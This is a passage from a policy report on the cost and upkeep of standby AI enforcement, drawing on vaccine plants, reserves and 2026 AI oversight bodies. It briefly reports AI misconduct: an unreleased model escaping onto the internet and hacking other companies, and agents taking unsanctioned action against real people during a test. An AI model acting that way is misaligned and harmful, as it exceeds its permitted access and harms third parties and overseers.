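This arrangement is weak because it depends on how many people want a flu shot. World capacity was only 500 million seasonal doses in 2006 and then grew quickly. But *The 2015 global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccine* reported that by 2015 it had fallen in the Americas and Europe, perhaps because demand there had dropped. Bloomberg's *Flu Vaccination Decline Raises Fears of a Deadlier US Winter* (2025) reported that the vaccine maker CSL expected American vaccination rates to fall by 12% that season. The following March, CSL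 Seqirus' *Industry Comments* (2026), a summary that four manufacturers reviewed, described a continued decline.

If millions of people skip their flu shots, a manufacturer may close a production line, which reduces pandemic readiness even though none of them chose to reduce it. One bad season is unlikely to cause a closure. Demand in 2022 was about 760 million doses, half of capacity, yet manufacturers had kept their plants.

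### Rotating supplies before they expire

Rotation gives supplies a routine use. The manager of a reserve sells or uses the oldest items before they expire and buys new ones, so the stock stays the same size without getting old. This works if ordinary users can take the items fast enough:

*N* ≤ *U* × (*L* − *r*)

Here *N* is the number of items in reserve, *U* the number that ordinary users take from it each year, *L* the shelf life in years and *r* the remaining life in years that users insist on. If a reserve holds 100 million masks that last five years, and hospitals want at least one year left on the masks they buy, the hospitals would have to take 25 million a year, which is less than 2% of normal American production.

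At $1 a mask, letting the stock expire costs $20 million a year, while selling 25 million masks a year at a 20% discount and replacing them would cost $5 million a year, plus handling.

Finland requires drug manufacturers and importers to hold several months' supply of certain medicines, which they can rotate through their ordinary sales. In the US, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS office that funds emergency drugs and vaccines, called for proposals for a similar scheme in *Ensuring American Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Resilience through Vendor Managed Inventory (VMI) Capabilities* (2026). Companies would buy, store, rotate and resell the active ingredients of medicines, and would have to turn them into finished drugs within ten days of notice. The government would keep priority access in public health emergencies for ten years after the contract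 ended. BARDA planned for the work to begin in the last quarter of 2026, so the scheme has no track record yet.

Rotation fails for products with no ordinary buyers, such as anthrax vaccine. It can also fail just before an emergency, when customers buy more and the company has a good commercial reason to sell the reserve. A contract therefore needs a minimum stock level and someone to check it. In its call, BARDA asks for real-time stock reports and immediate inspections.

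### When the daily job takes over

Routine use takes time away from emergency preparation, and budgets don't show this loss. Daily tasks have deadlines and people waiting for the results, while preparation can usually wait another week. Managers will therefore mostly choose the daily task, as British officials did when Brexit work displaced pandemic planning. The plutonium experiments that help keep nuclear testers in practice likewise follow a research schedule, so the amount of practice they provide depends on that schedule.

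An agency's mission can also drift over several years. An AI agency that tests models with the companies' cooperation will tend to hire people who are good at testing and easy to work with, since the daily job calls for both. After a few rounds of hiring, it may have nobody who has ever insisted on entering a building after the owner refused.

The agency can protect its readiness by setting aside working time that managers can't take back, such as 22 days a year for each inspector, which is a tenth of a 220-day working year. It should also recalculate its coverage every year. The surgeons' figures show how much daily work can change in four years without anyone deciding to reduce readiness.

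### People who work for someone else

A reserve consists of people with other jobs whom the government can call up. They get most of their practice in those jobs, which is especially useful in AI because methods change quickly. The government pays them to stay available and trains them in whatever their ordinary work doesn't cover.

Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps for AI because private employers can pay many times a government salary and official hiring is slow. The corps would advise the government in an emergency. They also suggest changing the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law on lending staff to federal agencies, so that agencies could borrow AI experts from companies. They do not work out how the corps would operate. Inspectors would be much harder to find than advisers, because an adviser can join a call the same afternoon, while an inspector needs legal authority,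 training in handling evidence and perhaps weeks away from work.

The first cost is the retainer, a yearly payment for staying available. Suppose each reservist gets $5,000 a year plus $600 a day for ten days of training. That comes to $11,000 a year, so 12 reservists would cost as much as one full-time inspector paid the same daily rate for 220 days. A retainer of that size would matter little to someone who earns several hundred thousand dollars, so reservists would have to care about the work, and their employers would have to agree to release them. American law protects the civilian jobs of military reservists, and AI reservists would probably need similar protection.

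Reservists also need security clearances before an emergency. If background checks take 120 days and begin only when ministers give the order, even skilled reservists will not be ready within a 60-day warning time. Clearances expire, so the agency would have to keep renewing them for people who might never serve.

Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. Many of the people who best understand large training runs work for the companies that would receive the order. They can't credibly inspect their own employer, and a rival would object to showing them its secrets. Former employees may still own shares in the company they left. The UN didn't have this problem in Iraq because it didn't need to recruit inspectors from Iraqi weapons factories.

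In an emergency, several organizations would also need the same people at once. Companies would need their engineers to carry out the suspension and answer inspectors' questions, and other governments might be calling the same academics. Suppose the example order needs 20 reservists, the agency has 40 on its list, and each has a 60% chance of being free. If those chances are independent, at least 20 will come about 93% of the time. But if half the list works for the companies under the order, only 20 people are eligible. On average 12 will come, and there is practically no chance that all 20 will. The 93% is also optimistic, because the chances aren't independent if a single crisis keeps many reservists busy at once, as it could.

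The agency could recruit more heavily from universities, independent testing groups and companies that don't train large models. Retired specialists have fewer conflicts of interest, but the nuclear test site's Retiree Corps shows how the members of such a group can become too old to help. The agency could check how many people on its list could actually come by phoning a random quarter of them on an ordinary weekday.

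### The American vaccine centres

In a standby contract, the state pays a company to keep a plant, its staff and its suppliers ready to start. The US tried this after the 2009 influenza pandemic, when the vaccine became widely available only after the virus had spread widely. In 2012 HHS signed contracts for three sites: Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore, a Novartis plant in North Carolina that later passed to CSL Seqirus, and a centre at Texas A&M University. Each site was to supply at least 50 million doses within four months of an influenza pandemic.

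GAO's *National Preparedness* (2014) reported nearly $440 million in awards over the first two years, including funding for a network of packaging plants. GAO's 2023 review of the programme counted about $400 million of public money for buildings, equipment and training at the three sites, which added about $205 million of their own.

| Site | Public money to set up | Government orders before COVID-19 | Payments to reserve capacity during COVID-19 | Outcome |
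|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent, Baltimore | $137 million | $32 million | $506 million | Contract ended in 2021 |
| CSL Seqirus, North Carolina | $90 million | None | None | Left in 2018 |
| Texas A&M | $177 million | $1 million | $272 million | Last site left when HHS announced the programme's end in 2022 |

HHS expected the sites to stay in practice by making products for other companies. Few companies used them, because they worried that the government would push them out in an emergency and because the sites had no record of making approved products of this kind. That left the government's own orders, which averaged $4 million a year for the whole programme and were mostly for small batches. Officials and one of the sites estimated that keeping a single facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. An internal review in 2018 found that two sites were using none of their available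 capacity and the third was using 7%.

BARDA, which ran the programme, avoided officially declaring the sites ready to provide development services, because it would then have owed them upkeep fees it couldn't pay. It asked for upkeep money, but HHS left this out of its budgets for fiscal years 2018 to 2020. BARDA's oversight also weakened, because a plant that isn't making anything is hard to assess.

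When COVID-19 arrived, BARDA spent almost $780 million to reserve capacity at the two remaining sites. The same sum would have paid for 13 to 26 years of upkeep at one site. Spending on upkeep alone might not have bought as much manufacturing space, but it would have given the staff time to learn how to use the space.

### Contamination in Baltimore

Federal agencies knew of the problems at Emergent's plant before large-scale production began. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic congressional staff for the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes two inspections in April 2020. BARDA found failures in the plant's quality systems. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that employees lacked training in their tasks and that the areas meant to prevent contamination were deficient.

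HHS nevertheless awarded Emergent a $628 million contract in May. In June the FDA told the company it did not consider the plant ready for commercial operations. Emergent began making AstraZeneca's vaccine on a commercial scale in late July, and later made Johnson & Johnson's in the same plant. In its reports to HHS that summer, Emergent acknowledged that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience.

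In October and November, Emergent lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbial contamination, and AstraZeneca's specialists blamed poor cleaning. In February 2021, employees took warning tags off two containers about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, then put them back that evening. The next month Johnson & Johnson detected a faulty batch, which turned out to contain material from AstraZeneca's vaccine. A company representative said that Emergent's staff had not been decontaminating or disposing of waste properly.

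Production stopped from April to July. By then quality failures had ruined about 240 million doses, and another 60 million expired in quarantine. The FDA eventually released about 180 million doses made before the pause. After the restart, Emergent or Johnson & Johnson rejected another 90 million, and the subcommittee's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) added 135 million more:

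240 million + 60 million + 90 million + 135 million = 525 million doses lost

HHS ended the contract in November 2021. According to the congressional report, Emergent had received $330 million under it. GAO's figure for reserved capacity is $506 million, and neither source explains the difference.

BARDA officials blame the plant's lack of regular work. A busy plant would have tested its quality systems and trained its workers before the pandemic, but Emergent was still doing both when production began. Inspectors also found poor record-keeping and failures to follow procedure at Texas A&M's main subcontractor. Little of this was strictly atrophy, because neither site had ever reliably made vaccines on that scale.

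The explanation is also convenient for BARDA, since it emphasizes missing money rather than the decision to go ahead after bad inspections. An Emergent executive said he had been warning senior colleagues about quality for several years. Idleness doesn't explain why employees hid warning tags, and the losses after the restart suggest that a year of practice was not enough to fix the plant.

### Paying for part of a working plant

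HHS replaced the centres with BioMaP, a consortium that includes drug manufacturers, their suppliers and companies that fill and package medicines. BARDA officials told GAO that larger manufacturers could keep their staff in practice through commercial work and would need less public money. But BioMaP had no dedicated funding when GAO reviewed it in early 2023, and BARDA had said in 2022 that it had only half the contracting staff it needed. The 2026 plan for rotating drug ingredients is one of the consortium's projects.

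HHS had already tried a contract with a working manufacturer. In December 2019 it agreed to pay Sanofi $226 million over six years to expand the company's capacity for a faster type of influenza vaccine to nearly 100 million pandemic doses, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). Sanofi already sold a seasonal version, so its staff could stay in practice through ordinary production. The contract averages $38 million a year, within the range for keeping one of the idle sites ready, but the prices aren't directly comparable because HHS was paying for expansion rather than upkeep.

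A government can also reserve future doses without paying for a plant. In an advance purchase agreement, the manufacturer promises a share of its pandemic production. CSL (2026) announced that it would supply Canada from a new Australian plant if WHO declared an influenza pandemic. Marsden and Mazur note that manufacturers must serve customers with such agreements first, so other buyers must wait. The promise also depends on the producing country allowing exports. During COVID-19, 104 countries restricted exports of vaccines or their raw materials.

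For the example order, a similar contract could reserve secure computing for evaluators. A data centre would rent it to researchers in normal times and hand it over to evaluators within two days of an order. Customers stayed away from the vaccine centres because they feared losing months of work, so the contract should set researchers' compensation in advance. It should also withhold part of the fee until the operator passes an unannounced, full-scale handover test, because the vaccine centres' small trial batches were poor preparation for commercial production.

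### Matching the method to what has to last

| What has to last | Most suitable method | Condition | Use in the example order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies | Rotation | Ordinary users want the same item | Batteries, cables and standard meters |
| Equipment | Routine use, or a contract with a working operator | The operator can interrupt other work quickly | Secure computing for evaluators |
| Common skills | Reserve | Enough people are free of conflicts | Reading logs and analysing power data |
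| Rare skills | Small permanent staff | Routine work and exercises together cover the skill | Securing evidence and dealing with refused entry |

Rare skills are the most expensive to keep because no other employer gives people practice in them. A reserve can supply people who read training logs in their regular jobs, but hardly anyone's job involves proving to a hostile company's lawyers that the logs are incomplete. The agency would need to employ at least three people with that skill, so that one resignation doesn't leave it with only one. It would also need to find them the closest real work available, such as unannounced checks of chip registers or joint inspections with a tax or competition authority.

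## AI enforcement bodies in 2026 and what wears them down

Standby AI enforcement would probably grow out of bodies that already test AI models, control chip exports or collect information from AI companies. Five such bodies in the United States and Europe are operating or about to start. Their staff regularly practise some parts of the example order, but none of the five is known to check whether a company has stopped a training run.

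Most of what went wrong at these bodies in 2026 had causes other than disuse. The White House took more control of the American testing centre, whose parent agency had already shrunk. AI progress also makes tests outdated while staff are still using them.

### The five bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models for the American government. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15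 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. CAISI has no legal power over companies, which let it test their models under voluntary agreements.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with much more money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts the loan and says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. According to AISI, the responsible department had one AI researcher when the institute's first chair arrived in June 2023, and the institute had more than 30 technical researchers within a year. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but companies use its findings. The safety documents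 that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

The European AI Office has the strongest powers of the five. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office began using one of its new powers about three weeks later, on 24 August, when it sent companies its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's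 first requests for information*). The listed powers mostly concern models that companies offer in Europe, and they do not include ordering a halt to a training run.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips and other sensitive technology. Its staff also answer companies' questions about the rules, so it is an obvious place to keep records of where chips go. In a later report, IFP recommends that the bureau track sales of American chips.

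New York's new office will begin with disclosure. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration for large developers has opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. But IFP says that neither this law nor a similar one in California would have required OpenAI to disclose a July 2026 incident in which one of its unreleased models got onto the internet and hacked other companies' systems.

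### Political control, staff cuts and growth at CAISI

CAISI changed directors twice within about three months. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns four days after he took over. The White House had realised that he was a former Anthropic researcher, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk cites. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* on the resignation that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director then took charge of CAISI, which still had no permanent head in early November.

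The administration also reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model evaluations. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House that month to ask it to let publication continue where possible. He noted that an executive order of 2 June had given the job of developing classified tests of models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency.

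In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That month President Trump also put the director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy, with a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

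These changes amount to political redirection. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in the summer that it was still testing models and doing research, so its evaluators were getting practice. Redirection could still lead to atrophy. If other agencies take over the tests of hacking ability, CAISI's specialists in that area will have less to do. Outside researchers also cannot find mistakes in results they never see. However, some people told ABC News that moving closer to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money.

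Staff cuts at NIST are a separate problem. Early in 2026, CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that NIST had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office, through resignations and other departures. Its information technology laboratory had lost about 89 people, leaving 289, a fall of roughly 24% if it hired nobody in the meantime. These totals do not show how many people left CAISI, and ABC News says only that the centre "has experienced departures".

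The layoffs of October 2025 are weaker evidence of damage to CAISI. Axios' *Scoop* gives two totals for the whole Commerce Department, about 600 from a government filing and about 440 from an official. Fewer than 40 were at NIST, in programmes for manufacturers and business performance. A judge temporarily blocked the dismissals. They threatened the export bureau more, because its dismissed staff included people who dealt with Silicon Valley and answered compliance questions. An agency that had to suspend training runs would need those contacts.

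CAISI may also grow. The president's fiscal 2027 budget requests $27 million for it. In June a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. A House rule kept the committee from going above $20 million, according to Transformer. An authorisation only sets a limit, and Congress still has to provide the money each year.

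Atrophy in the strict sense is hard to find at any of the five bodies, because they never had the ability to verify a halt in training. Their staff test models, handle exports or question companies. They are in much the same position as the vaccine plant in Baltimore, which had never reliably made vaccines on the scale the government needed.

### Tests and knowledge that go out of date

A test of what AI models can do loses value as the models improve, however often evaluators use it. Once every new model gets full marks, the test can no longer show which models are more dangerous. By contrast, a mask lasts for years in its box, and a crane remains useful as long as it can lift the load.

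One measure of the speed comes from software engineering. Researchers give models programming tasks and record how long skilled people need for the same tasks. IFP reports that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. Suppose the hardest task in a new test is *k* times as long as the longest that models can already manage. Models will catch up with it after:

*t* = 7 × log₂ *k* months

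The logarithm counts the doublings. A task eight times as long is three doublings away, or 21 months.

| Length of the hardest task, compared with what models can do now | Lifetime if ability doubles every 7 months | Lifetime if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 7 months | 4 months |
| 8 times as long | 21 months | 12 months |
| 32 times as long | 35 months | 20 months |

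If the length of tasks that models can do keeps doubling every seven months, a test meant to last five years would need tasks about 380 times as long as models can do when evaluators write it. If models can already do a day's work, those tasks would take one person more than a year and a half. Few agencies could write such tasks, let alone check the answers.

The four-month column is hypothetical, but progress may have sped up. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend, while the research group Epoch AI had seen no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The measure covers only software, so tests in other areas, such as biological knowledge, could stay useful for a longer or shorter time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has called for harder tests that "resist saturation even as capabilities advance".

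IFP itself is more optimistic in its budget proposal for CAISI, which says the centre's tests could run for many years before they need major updates. This may be true of the secure computers, the testing software and the scoring method, but the tasks will need replacing much sooner. If each task stays useful for 21 months, an agency with 210 tasks has to write ten new ones a month. This resembles the standing order for masks, except that nobody can buy the replacement tasks ready-made.

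Evaluators' knowledge ages in a similar way. Someone who leaves for two years will return to models that can complete tasks about 11 times as long as before. The research on skill decay found that people relearn old skills quickly, but a returning evaluator also has to learn things that nobody knew two years earlier. Standby evaluators therefore need regular work with current models as well as pay for staying on the list. They can do that work at the agency or, as in a reserve corps, with another employer.

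Keeping such people in government is difficult. IFP's estimates assume a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, although special hiring powers allow more. AI companies can pay many times as much. Burns's removal suggests that distrust of former employees of frontier developers is another obstacle, because many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them there, and a government that rules them out has few other places to recruit.

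CAISI and AISI also need companies to cooperate. According to IFP, the government's cybersecurity agency still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, even though the model's hacking ability was the main concern. In June the government blocked access to Mythos entirely. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a company that finds a dangerous ability in its next model may now hesitate to tell the government. So a body that relies on voluntary access may lose some of it by using force even once. The European AI Office can demand access, but a reluctant company can still answer slowly and say as little as possible.

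Records of chips go out of date because companies move chips between buildings, sell them or rent them to others. Suppose 10% of the chips in a register change location or owner each year and nobody updates the entries. After three years 73% of the entries would be correct, and after five years 59%. The outdated entries may also matter most, because a company that wanted to hide a training run would have good reason to use chips the government had lost track of. An agency could keep the register usable by requiring owners to report transfers and checking a random sample of sites every year.

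### AI tools as a remedy

Better AI could also slow the decline. An agency could use a model to search old case files, interview a departing inspector about past decisions, or play a company lawyer who refuses to let a trainee into the building. It could also use one to compare thousands of pages of AI training records with a site's power readings.

Some evidence comes from another part of NIST, which checks the encryption in products the government buys. Junior staff used to read hundreds of pages of documents for each product. CyberScoop reports that the office cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026, even though its laboratory had lost staff. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said this progress had come "in spite of the loss" and that the queue would be shorter if those staff had stayed. Automation could take over some of the remaining work,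 but he suggested that this could be difficult with the current number of staff. The 30 most recent projects still took 348 days on average. This work is more like checking a company's records against a standard than deciding whether its engineers are lying about a missing log.

AI could also help evaluators keep up with the models. Anthropic gave its models an open research problem in AI safety, and they improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. If models can also speed up test writing, each test will be useful for longer. Suppose a test will stay hard for 21 months from the day evaluators start work on it. Cutting the writing time from a year to three months would let them use it for 18 months instead of nine. Faster AI progress would make the test easy sooner, but it might also shorten the writing time.

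UK AISI has released a tool that stops a test run once the result is precise enough, so evaluators can use their computing time on results that are still uncertain.

The agency takes a risk if it depends on the companies it polices. If inspectors' software runs on a model made by the company under order, that company could cut off access or see what the inspectors are asking about. Inspectors couldn't be sure the model would flag its maker's evasions. The agency could instead keep a downloadable model on its own computers, which no company can switch off. That model might be weaker than the best commercial ones, and staff would have to test it on old cases and replace it periodically.

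AI tools can also cause unintended harm. During a routine test of hacking ability, AISI found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". An inspectorate that gave an agent access to a data centre's systems would need strict limits on what the agent could do there, and staff who knew how to enforce them.

A government might also treat the tools as a reason to keep fewer people. Sources told Axios in 2025 that the administration might replace some of the Commerce Department's technical work with AI. An agency that did this before anyone had tested the tools in a realistic inspection would have few people left to notice the tools' mistakes. Inspectors should therefore do some drills without the tools, to stay in practice and in case the software is unavailable in an emergency.

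### The example order, part by part

The table compares each part of the example order with the work of the five bodies and with the American government's restrictions on AI models in June 2026.

| Part of the order | Work that exercises it | What gets no known practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The June restrictions, and European information requests | Ordering a halt to training |
| Definition of a "large" run | Very little | Applying a definition to a run in progress |
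| Decision chain | The June restrictions | Deciding by a procedure agreed in advance |
| Inspectors | None of the five bodies' known work | Fitting meters and confirming that training has stopped |
| Evaluators | Frequent model tests at CAISI and AISI | Testing an unfinished model from a company that objects |
| Test tools and secure computing | The same model tests | Taking over an unfinished model at short notice |
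| Records of chips and data centres | Export controls | Following chips after resale or a move within the country |
| Contacts at companies | Voluntary testing, and European information requests | Reaching the person who can stop a run |

The June restrictions came closest to a real use of such powers. Less than two weeks after setting up a voluntary system for sharing models with the government, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. The episode showed that the American government can quickly issue an order against a frontier developer.

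The decision was disorganised. Seven officials had weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, according to a Politico report that Transformer cites, and none of them worked at CAISI. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the ban, but its results seem to have had little influence. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president. In a later emergency, ministers or officials could lose days of warning time to the same sort of argument. They could use a tabletop exercise to settle in advance who signs the order and whose technical advice the signer has to hear first.

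The restrictions also needed very little verification, because customers would have known if Anthropic had left Mythos available. By contrast, outsiders cannot see whether a training run inside a data centre has stopped.

IFP suggests that enforcement within one country may be possible without new technology, because companies fear legal action. That fear would probably be enough to enforce much of the order. An executive who signs a false statement risks prosecution, and engineers who know the truth can report it. But the threat is weaker if nobody in government can detect a violation, and it does little to deter a company that believes a few more weeks of training are worth a fine.

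To support agreements between countries, IFP proposes that the government and industry build sites for testing verification equipment and a data centre where outsiders can check what the chips are doing. If built, these would also give inspectors somewhere to practise. Staff could start a training run, order it to stop, and test whether inspectors with meters could detect a disguised restart.

Until someone employs and trains those inspectors, the evaluators' regular practice will do little to shorten the response time. In the earlier example, recruiting and training inspectors took 180 days, which lengthened the response from eight days to 187. Doubling the testing staff at CAISI and AISI would not change that figure.

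## What a standby AI enforcement unit would cost to keep ready

Keeping 120 people ready to carry out the example order would cost about $46.6 million a year. If the same people spent most of their time on evaluations and inspections that the government would buy anyway, the added cost of readiness would be $21.4 million. A caretaker team that only looked after the plans and records would cost $5.5 million, but would need about 18 months to build a unit and carry out the order. No such unit exists, so many of the inputs to these estimates are assumptions. Other agencies' accounts and data on the AI job market provide a rough check on some of them.

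### The yearly budget

We assume the unit has 50 inspectors in ten teams of five, 30 evaluators, 15 engineers who maintain the tests and tools, 15 people who track chips and data centres, and 10 lawyers and managers.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 120 × $300,000 | $36 million | Both assumed; sourced costs per person run from $228,000 to $499,000 |
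| Replacing people who leave | 20% of 120 × $150,000 | $3.6 million | Turnover at the top of a sourced range, replacement cost at the bottom of one |
| Renewing tests and tools | Lump sum | $5 million | Assumed |
| Outside costs of one full-scale exercise | Lump sum | $2 million | Assumed |
| Total | | $46.6 million | |

The $300,000 per person covers salary, benefits and overheads such as offices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accounts (2026) suggest this may be too low. Pay and benefits come to about $228,000 for each employee who works directly on the commission's main tasks, or $499,000 with support staff and overheads included. At that rate the unit would cost $70.4 million a year. IFP's plan for CAISI budgets $84 million for 184 staff, or $457,000 per person, compared with $388,000 per person for the whole budget here.

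The 20% turnover comes from AI companies. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire on how many recent hires had stayed. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023 and count who was still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic kept 80% and Meta kept 64%. If people leave at a steady rate, the yearly losses are:

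1 − √0.80 = 11% at Anthropic

1 − √0.64 = 20% at Meta

A unit that is waiting for an order could lose people faster than either company.

Replacing an employee costs between half and twice their annual salary, according to Fortune (2023). Route Fifty's *Replacing a Government Employee Can Cost 150% of Worker's Salary* (2021) puts the upper end for government staff at 150%. Applying 150% to the full $300,000 would raise the replacement bill from $3.6 million to $10.8 million. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because the $300,000 includes overheads as well as salary.

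The $5 million for tests and tools would buy little AI hardware. IFP says a single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million and an ideal cluster for developing verification tools might cost tens of millions. Buying a $30 million cluster that lasted five years would add $6 million a year, so the unit would do better to borrow or rent one. The $2 million for the exercise is also modest compared with the large nuclear-test inspection exercises, which cost roughly $7 million to $10 million each.

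The unit would hold four three-day drills a year, in line with the three-month refresher interval, and one ten-day exercise. That takes 22 days per person:

22 × 120 = 2,640 person-days

With 220 working days each, the staff have 26,400 person-days a year, and the drills and the exercise take 10% of them. That time is worth $3.6 million, which is already in the pay bill, so it is not an extra cost. The share may be slightly higher in practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects each employee to do 1,481 hours of direct work a year, or about 185 eight-hour days, after leave, training and general administration. With 185 days each, the drills and the exercise would take 12% of the staff's time.

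### Three designs

The dedicated unit's only job is to prepare for the order. The 15-person caretaker team costs $4.5 million. Replacing three of its members a year costs another $450,000, and records, stored equipment and a few tabletop exercises cost $550,000.

A shared unit has the same 120 people as the dedicated one, but they spend 70% of their time on evaluations and inspections for which the state already has a use. Readiness pays for the other 30% of their time, which covers the drills and exercise, upkeep of records and practice in the rare skills. It also bears the full cost of turnover, tools and the exercise:

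0.30 × $36 million + $3.6 million + $5 million + $2 million = $21.4 million

| Design | Yearly cost of readiness | Time to carry out the order | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated unit | $46.6 million | 3 months | Good staff get bored and leave |
| Shared unit | $21.4 million | 3 months | Daily work crowds out drills |
| Caretaker team | $5.5 million | 18 months | The unit arrives too late |

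These times are assumptions too. The eight days used in earlier examples cover only proving that training has stopped at known sites. The three months also include time to test the half-trained models and search for undeclared sites. The caretaker team needs the same three months, plus 15 months to hire, vet and train 105 more people.

The shared unit is cheaper only if someone wants its other work. The government still spends $46.6 million in total, and $25.2 million of that comes out of the budget for evaluations and inspections. If a legislature cut that budget, the readiness budget would have to cover the difference, or the unit would lose most of its staff. If the state could find useful work for only half of the staff's time, readiness would cost $28.6 million.

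### When the extra cost pays for itself

Whether it is worth paying for a faster response depends on how often the government is likely to need it and how much harm a delay would do. The break-even point is:

*B* = *C* ÷ (*p* × *m*)

Here *C* is the extra yearly cost compared with the caretaker team, *p* the chance in any year that the government gives the order, and *m* the number of months saved. *B* is the cost of a month's delay at which the faster design pays for itself. With an assumed 5% chance and 15 months saved:

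dedicated unit: $41.1 million ÷ (0.05 × 15) = $54.8 million

shared unit: $15.9 million ÷ (0.05 × 15) = $21.2 million

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, a month's delay would have to do as much harm as five or six deaths for the dedicated unit to be worth its cost, and as much as two deaths for the shared unit.

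That harm has to be a net figure, because suspending training also delays whatever good the models would have done. If an order to suspend training is a mistake, a delay in enforcing it is a benefit. Someone who expects most such orders to be mistakes should not pay for either unit, however cheap it is.

The dedicated unit also has to be worth the extra $25.2 million a year it costs compared with the shared one, which is a much harder test. If it were one month faster because its staff had no other work to hand over, a month's delay would have to cost more than $504 million to justify the extra spending.

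The formula slightly favours the caretaker team because it leaves out the cost of rebuilding. If a rushed rebuilding programme cost $60 million, a 5% yearly chance of needing it would add $3 million to the caretaker team's expected yearly cost. The dedicated unit's break-even point would then fall from $54.8 million to $50.8 million.

### Changing the assumptions

Nobody can measure the chance that the order will come in a given year. A yearly chance of 5% is quite high, since it means a 40% chance of at least one order in ten years.

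| Assumption changed | Break-even for the dedicated unit, per month | Break-even for the shared unit, per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $54.8 million | $21.2 million |
| Chance of use 1% a year | $274 million | $106 million |
| Chance of use 10% a year | $27.4 million | $10.6 million |
| Turnover 10% a year | $52.7 million | $19.1 million |
| Turnover 50% a year | $61.1 million | $27.5 million |
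| 6 months of warning left after the decision | $68.5 million | $26.5 million |
| 12 months of warning left | $137 million | $53 million |
| 18 months of warning left | Never pays | Never pays |

Even 50% annual turnover would add only $5.4 million to the budget. That rate is more plausible than it looks. Britain's AI Security Institute asks recruits to be able to stay for at least 24 months, according to Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, a job advertisement. If everyone left after exactly two years, half the unit would leave each year and nobody would take part in more than two full-scale exercises. Most of the damage would not show up in the budget.

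Warning time matters much more. If 12 months remain after ministers decide, the caretaker team would be six months late and the dedicated unit would be on time, so the dedicated unit would avoid only six months of delay. If 18 months remain, both would be on time and the cheaper design would be the better choice.

The calculation assumes that every month of delay does the same harm, which is doubtful. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, it would grow by about a third in three months and become six times as long in 18 months. Later months of delay could therefore do much more harm than early ones.

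Acting late may also achieve nothing at all, in which case the number of months is irrelevant. If between 3 and 18 months of warning remain, the dedicated unit succeeds and the caretaker team fails. The question is then whether success is worth more than:

$41.1 million ÷ 0.05 = $822 million

The shared unit would cost $318 million. Neither unit could finish the whole order with less than three months left, but both could still stop the known runs within about eight days, which might be the most important part of the order.

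### Costs to companies

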